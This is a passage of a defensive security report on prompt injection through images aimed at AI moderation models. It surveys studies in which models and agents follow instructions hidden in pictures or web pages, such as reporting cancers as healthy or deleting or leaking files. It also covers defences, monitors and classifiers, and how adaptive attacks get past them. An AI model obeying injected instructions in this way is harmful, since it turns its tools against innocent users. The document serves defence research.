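These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test involved no images. The probes were harmless questions that nobody had tuned to succeed. Current models may score much higher, although an attacker would also try harder. The test could easily be adapted to moderation by putting the same sentence once in the policy and once in an image, then comparing what the model does.

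### Making a model say what the picture says

*Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions written in an image could replace a model's answer. The researchers sent everyday photographs to GPT-4-turbo, five times each per setting, and counted a success when the model returned a fixed string instead of a description. With large, brightly coloured text, twelve phrasings of the instruction succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts. When the researchers matched the text's colour to the background so that people would hardly notice it, the best of three methods reached 64%. An earlier wording in the same colour and position had reached only 41%.

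These rates probably overstate the danger to a moderation model. GPT-4-turbo received only the photograph, without any platform rules that might have competed with the text in it. The researchers could also read the model's replies, which let them test many phrasings and keep the one that worked best. Someone who uploads a picture to a moderated platform usually learns only whether the post stays up.

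In Zhu's test with faint text, the model had another task, naming a pet's breed, and without an attack it was right for 91.0% of the photographs. The attack succeeded 37.6% of the time with the faintest text, 65.4% with text of intermediate strength, and 76.6% with the strongest. Each rate is the best of up to 15 combinations of letter size and repetition, so an attacker with a single try should expect a lower one.

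Yang and colleagues altered pixels instead of adding text. They tested six open models on 500 pictures from each of three collections, and the attack's success rate averaged 66.36% but varied widely. On one collection, it succeeded in 96.08% of attempts against BLIP-2, a model from 2023, and in 12.75% against Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six. The highest success rate against Qwen2.5-VL on any collection was 29.41%.

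For comparison, they also tried an existing attack that writes the instruction into the picture as legible text, and it succeeded in less than 5% of attempts on average. Nagaraja and colleagues, by contrast, found that legible text nearly always worked. The results probably differ because most of the six models are small and old, and such models often read an instruction without following it, as in Zhu's preliminary tests. A platform that picks a more capable model for better verdicts therefore also gets one that is better at following instructions in images, unless its developer has trained it to resist them.

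### Making a model miss what it was asked to find

Moderation is more like medical diagnosis than like naming breeds, because the model examines a picture for a problem and the attacker wants it to report that there is none. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They asked four models to describe 18 medical images, each showing a confirmed cancer, using a fixed template. The injected text told the model to report the organ as healthy. The researchers made 594 attacks without access to the models' internals.

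| Model | Missed the cancer without attack | Missed it under attack | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate here is the increase in missed cancers, apart from rounding. It appears to combine three ways of delivering the instruction: typed into the prompt, written in the picture, and written in another picture shown just before. The last was less harmful overall. The text's visibility mattered for only some models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of the cancers when the text was faint and 69% when it was easy to see, while GPT-4o and Reka Core did about as badly with faint or tiny text as with large print.

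The test used only 18 images, and all four models are now old. It still resembles a moderation verdict more closely than any other test here, because the model had a real task and a form to fill in, and the injected text reversed its finding. The equivalent in moderation would be an attack meant to get a violating post approved.

### From wrong answers to real actions

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results, often without anyone watching. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text on a screen could make agents take harmful actions. The researchers built copies of five services (Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client) and put instructions into pop-ups, chat messages and emails. A user gave the agent an ordinary task, such as finding cheap glasses, but the page contained instructions to do something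 else, such as sending out or deleting a private file. The attacker knew nothing about the user or the model. The researchers ran each of the 306 cases three times.

Computer-use agents work from screenshots and can control a whole machine. Two of them, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the harmful task in 0% to 51.3% of cases, depending on the service. The highest figure comes from Messenger, which accounted for only about 23 of the 306 cases. The six models tested as browser-use agents, which work only inside a web browser, completed the task in 16.7% to 100% of cases. These agents could also read the page's source code, which contained the same instructions as text, so their rates don't measure the effect of the image alone.

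On the Amazon copy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the harmful task in 31.7% of cases as a computer-use agent and in 100% as a browser-use agent. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the protections that Anthropic builds into its computer-use system. Those protections may explain only part of the gap, because the browser-use agent could also read the source code and was tested on a different set of cases.

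The newer of the two Claude models was more vulnerable on some services. On Booking.com, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected the attack and refused in 64.4% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 16.7%.

In a smaller experiment that is highly relevant to moderation, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same malicious emails with two tasks. It attempted the harmful action in 96.67% of cases when asked to reply to the emails and in 16.67% when asked to summarise them. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send another looks like part of the task.

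A moderation model routinely suspends and deletes accounts, so a request to delete one is close to its normal work. If the same pattern holds here, the deletion tool makes an injection more likely to succeed as well as more damaging when it does. This hypothesis still needs to be tested on moderation models, because the evidence comes from one model on one service.

### A vendor's claims about newer models

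The experiments so far mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. DeepKeep (2026), which sells security products for AI systems, claimed in July that text hidden in images also works on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. In its main example, a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. An image in the code repository contained hidden instructions, and the model added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use.

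DeepKeep reported that success rates varied between models, but its announcement doesn't include the rates or the number of trials, so the attack could work rarely or most of the time. The company also says that the models would flag and refuse the same attack in typed text, which is the opposite of what Balakrishnan and colleagues found for harmful requests. Both could be true, since a developer can train a model to spot injected text in a code repository without training it to spot the same words in a picture. But DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and its claim that researchers had published little more than one paper on this kind of attack is hard to reconcile with the studies above.

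### What developers report about current models

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model and that includes safety test results. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 says the model, when acting as an agent, resists misuse and attacks as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, with the largest gains against prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

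This is a big improvement on the older agents in VPI-Bench, whose rates don't describe today's best models. Calling the problem "solved" goes too far, though. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks people will try, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The sample can't be random, because attackers look for whatever the tests left out. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded last December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

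A low attack success rate in one setting is also poor evidence of a low rate in another. VentureBeat reports that, in February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

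In older results from Gray Swan, success rates also rose with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Attacks on competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had success rates as high as 92%.

Anthropic's system cards cover tool use and repeated attempts fairly well, but they cover images less directly. The card for Opus 4.6 has separate sections for tool use, coding, computer use and browser use, but none for images that strangers upload. Computer use is the closest, because the model sees the attacker's text in a screenshot. Opus 4.6 also did much worse in computer use than in coding, although the two settings differ in many ways besides the use of screenshots.

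### The results side by side

| Test | Models | What counted as success | Trials | What the attacker knew or could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagaraja and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Fixed string instead of a description | Five runs per picture and setting | Could query the model | 73–100% with visible text, up to 64% with hidden text |
| Zhu | Llava-Next-72B | Chosen wrong answer | 500 pictures | Knew the answer options | 37.6–76.6% |
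| Yang and colleagues | Six open models | Attacker's task instead of the user's | 500 pictures from each of three collections | Knew the exact prompt and had similar models | 66.36% on average |
| Clusmann and colleagues | Four models from 2024 | Increase in missed cancers | 594 attacks | No access to internals | 33–67% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | Drop in accuracy | 100 clips | Could alter the video | From 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
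| Cao and colleagues, computer use | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Harmful task completed | About 219 cases, three runs | Knew neither user nor model | 0–51.3% |
| Cao and colleagues, browser use | Six models, including GPT-5 | Harmful task completed | About 87 cases, three runs | Knew neither user nor model | 16.7–100% |
| DeepKeep | Four models, including GPT-5.2 | Unauthorised action | Not published | Could place an image in a code repository | Not published |
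| Graphical interface, from VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attack got through | Up to 200 attempts | Could keep trying | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Browser use, from The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Attack got through | 129 scenarios | Could place text on a web page | 0% |
| Gray Swan test, from The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Attack got through | 15 attempts | Could keep trying | 2.0% |

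Averaging these figures or ranking the models by them would be a mistake, because "success rate" has several meanings in the table. Clusmann and colleagues subtracted the cancers that a model would have missed anyway, which gives GPT-4o a rate of 67%. Counting every wrong report under attack, as Zhu counted wrong breeds, would have given 89% for the same results.

Sources also differ in how they calculate success rates. Anthropic's post on browser security reports the share of individual attacks that worked when an attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. This was 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without extra safeguards. The 78.6% figure for Opus 4.6 is the share of cases in which at least one of the first 200 attempts worked. If exactly one of 100 attempts succeeds in every environment, the first method gives 1% and the second gives 100%.

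The actions requested in the tests also varied widely. Saying a fixed string breaks no rule, so a model has little reason to refuse, but developers train models not to send someone's bank details to a stranger. Deleting an account falls somewhere between the two. It is serious, but a moderation model does it legitimately every day, and a single request to do it doesn't look harmful in itself.

### The missing test of a moderation model

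None of these studies gave a moderation model tools that act on accounts. Nagaraja and colleagues name content moderation as an application at risk, but they tested only descriptions of photographs. The case of A's beach picture and B's account is therefore an inference. Experiments have shown that models can read instructions in images, that they sometimes follow them in place of their assigned task, and that agents that do so have taken real actions through their tools. How often these steps would occur together in a moderation service is unknown.

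The rate may be lower than in the older experiments because newer models resist injection better and A can't see the platform's prompt or the model's replies. A moderation prompt also tells the model to look for misconduct, which might make it treat A's request as a violation. But the rate may also be higher, because the injected request matches the model's normal work. The evidence is stronger for altered verdicts than for deleted accounts, since the medical studies tested models that had to report what they saw and found that text in the picture could reverse the report.

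A platform could run the missing test on a copy of its own system with invented accounts. It would add text requesting account actions to a few thousand ordinary pictures, submit them as posts, and count the calls to the suspension and deletion tools that target anyone other than the poster. It should also submit the same pictures without the text, because the model may sometimes suspend the wrong person without an attack, and counting those cases would overstate the attack's success rate.

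## Training and filters meant to stop injected instructions

A platform can train its moderation model not to follow instructions in images, warn the model about them in its prompt, or screen the model's inputs and outputs. All of these defences need a model to tell injected instructions from ordinary content. They do well in tests against a fixed list of known attacks, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports getting past twelve defences by adapting the attacks to each one. These defences are also especially hard to use in moderation, because honest posts often contain text that looks like instructions.

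### Training a model to rank its sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes training the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. The operator's instructions usually rank highest, then the user's, then whatever a tool returns. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels. It reports that the original version had three levels and that its developers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between them.

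The software labels each part of the input with its source. The model can still produce the same kinds of output as before, but with different probabilities. In the running example, A's photograph reaches the model through the tool for reading posts, so the software labels it as tool output. The model should then give the writing in the sand less weight than the platform's rules.

This only works if the labels are right. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because the model has learned to give more influence to anything with a privileged label. If a platform joins its instruction, its policy and the post into a single message, all three have the same rank.

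Even with correct labels, the ranking only settles conflicts between instructions. A bare request to delete B conflicts with the rules, but a false claim that B sells stolen bank cards doesn't. It is also unclear how well the ranking works for images, which the original experiments couldn't test because GPT-3.5 accepted only text.

### Training on marked data fields

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to expect the instruction in one marked field and the data in another. In the training examples, the data field contains an injected instruction, and the correct answer ignores it. StruQ uses ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, while SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

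Both methods come from work on text, but Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, tested Meta SecAlign, a later version, on pictures. They pasted a white block with an instruction in black print onto one side of each picture and asked two small models about the rest of it. Without a defence, the models fully carried out the injected instruction for 4.6% and 8.3% of the pictures. After SecAlign training, both rates fell to 0.0%, but the larger model's accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 59.3% to 51.0%.

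Hong and colleagues' own method, ERASE, avoided most of that loss. It uses two copies of the model. One stays fixed and receives the picture with the injected text painted over. The other receives the attacked picture, and training reduces the difference between their predictions for each next piece of a word:

ℓₜ = KL( π_base(· | x̄, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

Here x̄ is the input with the text painted over, x is the attacked input, and y₍<t₎ is the output so far. π_base is the fixed copy and π_θ is the copy in training. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. The model therefore learns to answer as if the injected text weren't there, and nobody has to locate the text after training. ERASE also reduced the attack's success rate to 0.0%, and the larger model answered 59.7% of questions about attacked pictures correctly, compared with 46.6%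 without a defence.

A moderation service would have to be careful with ERASE, because the text the model learns to disregard could be the violation. If the model learned to ignore every command in a picture, it would ignore A's request but might also miss a poster telling people to attack someone. Hong and colleagues' test wouldn't reveal this problem, because the correct answers never depended on the injected text.

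### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

Some defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, along with instructions for how the model should treat each. Hong and colleagues say the markers are applied to the untrusted text, while Nasr and colleagues say they are applied to the trusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the trusted request after the untrusted material. Both methods need few resources and work with any model, but the model can still follow the injected instructions.

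A platform can also put markers around a picture, or tell the model that writing in pictures never comes from the operator. Hong and colleagues tested two defensive prompts on their pictures. Neither helped much with the smaller model. With the larger one, the attack succeeded slightly more often, in 10.4% of cases with one prompt and 11.9% with the other, compared with 8.3% without either.

*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports tests on three much stronger models. Without a defence, pictures optimised to trigger a tool call succeeded in 47% of cases on GPT-5.5, 47% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The defences included warning the model about instructions in images, blurring the picture by halving its resolution and scaling it back up, and giving the model an OCR transcript along with the picture. No single defence brought the rate close to zero on all three models, even though the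 attackers had not adapted the pictures to the defences.

### OCR followed by a text classifier

Another option is to extract the text from each picture with an OCR program and pass it to a small classifier trained to recognise injections. The software blocks or flags the picture if the classifier's score is above a threshold. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) notes that such classifiers don't examine the pixels, so they miss whatever the OCR program misses.

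Classifiers also do worse on text unlike their training data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on text that tools return to agents. One classifier, PIGuard, had trained on complete inputs from a benchmark made of emails, tables and code, and it caught 95.1% of the injections there. It caught 2.1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents handle tasks such as email, banking and travel booking. In both cases, Liu set the threshold so that PIGuard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. At its normal threshold, PIGuard labeled the message "Password updated." an attack with full confidence.

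The best classifier, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the injections on AgentDojo and 100% on another agent benchmark, with almost no false alarms. It had been trained on the kind of text agents see. A platform should therefore test a classifier on text transcribed from its own users' pictures before relying on it. Liu tested only text and fixed attacks, and he treats his detection rates as upper bounds.

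### A second model that inspects the image

A platform can ask a second vision-language model for a yes-or-no answer on whether the picture contains an injected instruction, instead of extracting the text. This model can detect things that a transcript leaves out, such as a fake system message pasted over a photograph.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors of injected instructions on images from attacks on web agents. GPT-4o caught between 75% and 94% of screenshots with visible injected text, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of harmless images. It caught at most 3% of images with nearly invisible pixel changes. Flagging an image if any of five detectors flagged it raised the average detection rate from 38% to 50%, but 14% of harmless images were then wrongly flagged.

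Newer detectors do better on the same kinds of pictures. *MPIDetector* (2026) reports that three models caught between 86.3% and 98.9% of malicious images. However, some of the harmless images in its dataset are yoga photographs from the Yoga-82 collection. It is much easier to tell a yoga photograph from an attacked web page than to tell a harmless screenshot from a malicious one, so false-alarm results on these photographs would be of little use for predicting false alarms in moderation.

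The inspecting model also has to read the attacker's text, so it has the same weakness as the model it protects. An attacker needs a picture that gets past both models, which is harder but not impossible. A model that can spot an injection may still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested fifteen models on carrying out tasks on web pages and, separately, on detecting attacks in the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the separate test. A separate check can therefore catch attacks that the moderation model would follow, even if the same model does both jobs.

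### Monitoring proposed tool calls

A monitor can also wait until the model requests an action. One such monitor, MELON, records the agent's tool calls during a normal run, then runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same call appears in both runs, MELON flags an injection, on the assumption that the tools' output caused the call.

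This could work fairly well for account deletions. In the second run, the model would receive A's photograph without the platform's rules and would only have to summarise it. It would have no reason to delete anyone, so a second deletion call would suggest that the writing in the sand caused it. A real advertisement for stolen cards shouldn't trigger a suspension in the second run, since the model would have no rule to enforce. But the check could still miss a false claim about B if the model acts on it only when applying the rules.

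MELON roughly doubles the number of model runs and can interfere with legitimate tasks. In text-only tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 58% of its tasks with MELON, compared with 74% without it.

### What happened when attackers adapted

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that a defence has to withstand such attacks before anyone calls it secure. Of the twelve defences they tested, ten target prompt injection and two target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves.

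Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers introducing those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo, the new attacks raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign from the reported 2% to 96%. Against StruQ, they succeeded in every case.

The table compares defences tested on AgentDojo using two models. "Fixed" is the success rate of one standard attack from the benchmark, and "adaptive" is the success rate of an automated search with up to 800 attempts per case.

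| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive | Tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
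| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (tool-call monitor) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show that a fixed test can be misleading. The standard attack never worked on this model, even without a defence, so a platform that relied on that test would have concluded that there was nothing to fix. PIGuard resisted the attacks on Gemini best, but it also cut the share of tasks that Gemini completed almost in half (last column).

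These rates are probably higher than an ordinary uploader would achieve. The search had access to the agent's response to each attempt, which an uploader usually can't see. Each attempt also requires an upload, which may get the account suspended. Still, the successful searches typically needed far fewer than 800 attempts. The median was 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence, and an attacker with several accounts could make that many uploads. If the platform uses a publicly available classifier, the attacker can also practise on a private copy.

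Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%.

All of these tests used text. Hong and colleagues and *Repeat-After-Me* used pictures but did not adapt the attacks to the defences, so their results may be as misleading as the fixed-attack columns in the table. Attackers can also vary more in a picture, because they can change the text's appearance as well as its wording.

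### Defences published since

Zhan and colleagues found this before Nasr and colleagues did, bypassing eight defences with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that defences which did well on fixed attacks could fail once attackers optimised against them.

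Some developers now make narrower claims. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method that it claims is robust only to fixed attacks. Its developers also tried an automated adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attack never got close enough to succeeding to learn from its attempts. They didn't count that failure as evidence of security and call robustness to adaptive attacks an open question.

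*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes Pictionary, a defence that turns all untrusted text into pictures before the model reads it, because models follow instructions in pictures less readily than typed ones. Pictionary was tested against adaptive attacks, and the attackers included seven experts who spent 144 hours on the task. On AgentDojo, it cut the worst-case attack success rate from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

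A moderation service could use Pictionary for captions, usernames and OCR transcripts, but it wouldn't help with A's photograph, which is already a picture. Zhang and colleagues say it offers no protection against image-based attacks. They also found that training a model on harmless instructions in pictures weakens the protection, so a future model could lose it while learning to help with photographed worksheets.

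The models have also improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of adaptive attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when the attacker had the largest budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse in Nasr and colleagues' tests, although the two tests differ. An attacker with the largest budget would still have about a one in three chance of success against Gemini 4 Argon.

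*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only type that held up used ordinary program code to check the model's answers for secrets before sending them on, and no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. Checking for known secrets is much simpler than checking for unjustified account deletions, but the result favours designs that don't depend on recognising an attack.

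### Why honest posts set off detectors

Text addressed to an AI system is unusual in a bank statement, so a detector can reasonably treat it as suspicious. On a social network, people post jokes about fooling chatbots, cartoons of someone giving orders to a robot, and screenshots of threats they have received. They also ask followers to report an account until the platform bans it. These posts look a lot like A's request. They may also break a rule against organised harassment, so the moderation model has to read them.

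Detectors often rely on surface features that some harmless posts share with attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding one word common in attacks to harmless text raised refusal rates by 40 to 50%. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data. It wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless texts they gave it on security-related topics. They chose those texts to provoke false alarms, so the figure doesn't predict the rate on a real platform. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that combined defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless documents, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical manuals.

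Ordinary posts cause fewer false alarms. *WAInjectBench* includes 806 harmless comments and issue reports from Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. One text detector that Liu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 0.25% of them, and another flagged 2%. A social network would have to measure its own rate, which would depend on how many of its posts contain jokes, threats and screenshots.

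The closest test to moderation involves models that detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) reports that, with sufficiently capable models, stronger defences against injection did little harm to judgments of honest sites. This is encouraging because a phishing detector also judges material from attackers. But the result may not carry over to moderation, because an honest social media post may give orders to an AI system as a joke, while an honest shop's website has little reason to do so.

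### A base-rate example

Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives 10 million images a day and 100 of them contain injected instructions. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest images.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest images | about 50,000 | about 9,950,000 | 9,999,900 |

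The chance that a flagged image is really an attack is

P(attack | flag) = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

where r is the share of images that are attacks, c is the share of attacks caught, and f is the false-alarm rate. With these numbers the result is 0.19%, or about one flag in 530. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each flagged image, the platform would need about 417 hours of work a day, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts, to find 95 attacks.

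This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The detector classifies 99.5% of the images correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% correctly. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) makes the same point about a public collection of attacks on an email assistant. Fewer than 1% of the attempts fully succeeded, so it is easy to predict success with high accuracy but hard to do so with good precision and recall.

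For half of the flags to be real attacks, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 attack-free images. Current tests are far too small to show such a low rate. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs in Liu's study, but at the 95% confidence level its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.9%, or about 88,000 images a day on this platform. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-alarm rate of the frontier models in *BrowseSafe++*, but its best result, 3.77%, would mean about 377,000 false alarms a day.

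The detector may also miss more than five attacks in 100, because the 95% detection rate was measured on a particular set of test attacks and attackers can change theirs. Someone who finds a picture that gets past the detector can reuse it with other victims' names until the platform notices. Even with only five misses, if all 100 attacks came from one person who wanted B's account deleted, that person would get five chances to have the moderation model follow the instruction.

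### What a filter is still good for

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Many attackers will copy an image that worked for someone else, and a filter that recognises it can easily stop them. The filter's flags also help investigators trace an unexpected deletion to its cause.

A platform can reduce the number of false alarms by running the filter only when the moderation model requests a suspension or deletion. Suppose the model does this for 10,000 posts a day, including all 100 attacks. The same detector would then flag 95 attacks and about 50 posts without injected instructions, which one person could review in little more than an hour. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher among these posts, because threats and calls for harassment are common in them, but even a 5% rate would produce only about 500 false alarms.

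A platform that rejects every flagged picture will block people who post evidence of threats against them. It can instead leave the post up for normal review and withhold only the automatic account action, so a false alarm usually causes only a delay.

Running the filter only when the model requests an account action misses attacks meant to get a violating post approved. When such an attack succeeds, the model returns "allowed" and requests no action, so the filter never runs. To catch these attacks, the platform would have to screen all 10 million images and deal with the 50,000 false alarms.

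## From a hijacked model to a deleted account

Suppose A's photograph gets past every filter and the moderation model follows the request in the sand. At that point nothing has happened to B. The model has only produced a few words of structured text, and B loses the account only if software acts on them. Four things have to be true for that:

- The model has a tool that can delete accounts.
- The model can choose which account the tool acts on.
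- The credentials behind the tool permit the deletion.
- Nothing stops the call on its way to the database.

A platform decides all four when it builds the service, but it can only estimate how often its model will follow an injected instruction. This matters because attackers can keep trying. If each upload independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty uploads would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the model cannot delete accounts, the chance is zero however many pictures A uploads.

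Developers can easily meet these conditions by accident. A model that can run database commands or send arbitrary web requests may be able to delete accounts, even if none of its tools has "delete" in its name. In Trail of Bits' demonstration, the tool that leaked the calendar was a general connector between applications. Credentials, which are secrets such as keys that a program sends with a request to prove its identity, can also grant too many permissions. A developer who reuses the key from the staff's administration panel gives the moderation service every permission the staff have.

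### What the database receives

In the running example, the account database receives a request consisting of the moderation service's credential, the operation "delete" and B's username. The credential is genuine, so the database deletes B's account just as it would delete a spammer's. A doesn't need to steal the credential, because the program that runs the model attaches it to every call.

The request doesn't mention the photograph. The platform could require a reason for every deletion, which would help investigators. But if the model supplies the reason, a model following A's instruction can write "violates rule 4".

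*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in an office. A user asks an AI agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains a payment request. The agent forwards this request to a finance agent without passing on the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify which program is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email caused the call. A moderation service that uses one model to review posts and another to carry out penalties could fail in the same way.

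*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Among other measures, it proposes making every agent's authority cryptographically traceable to a permission that a human granted. This would do little to help B, because the trace would lead from the deletion to the platform's genuine standing permission to enforce its rules. A granted no authority to anyone, so A wouldn't appear in the trace.

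### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The person making a request tricks it into using authority that the person lacks. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

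Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's permissions for the user's files and its own for the statistics, but no way to specify which it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, a moderation model may label posts for a year without putting anyone's account at risk. If a developer then adds a deletion tool, every picture the model reads becomes a possible route to the account database, even though the model and the rules haven't changed.

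An obvious fix was to make the compiler refuse certain file names. Hardy rejected it because there were sensitive files besides the billing file, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. A list of accounts that the moderation model may not delete has the same weakness, since it protects only the people on it.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them, and so couldn't pass one to the compiler. Hardy considered it a sign of poor design when a system handles a target's name separately from the permission to change it. The image service's deletion tool has this flaw, because it gets the name from A's picture and the permission from the service's credential.

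A language model is harder to repair than a compiler. A compiler that overwrites the billing file will do it again when someone repeats the command, so an engineer can find the fault and confirm the fix. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a model's decisions are probabilistic and that the hostile request arrives inside content instead of as an explicit command. An engineer who resubmits A's photograph may get the label "allowed" and no deletion. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends designing for this weakness. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of as a form of code injection.

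*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition. A user U sends a request to a deputy D, and as a consequence D exercises a right r over an object o, where

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)

Priv is the set of permissions the user and the deputy each hold, so the user lacks this permission and the deputy has it. The definition fits the running example if U is A, D is the moderation service, o is B's account and r is the right to delete it.

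However, the definition also fits an honest user report. Suppose A reports B for selling stolen bank cards and the service rightly suspends B. A had no permission to suspend B, but A's report led the service, which had that permission, to do it. Moderation is supposed to let people without authority trigger penalties in this way. For moderation, the definition must therefore also require that the platform's rules don't call for the action. The platform can't check this in the database, as it can with permissions, because the database doesn't record whether a post broke a rule.

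*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a similar definition, with the example of an employee who asks an AI agent for everyone's salaries. The agent can read the personnel database, but the employee can't. Under the framework, the agent should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own. That is a good rule for an assistant that works for the person making the request, but a platform needs its moderation model to impose penalties that no uploader would authorise.

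### Three ways to set the permissions

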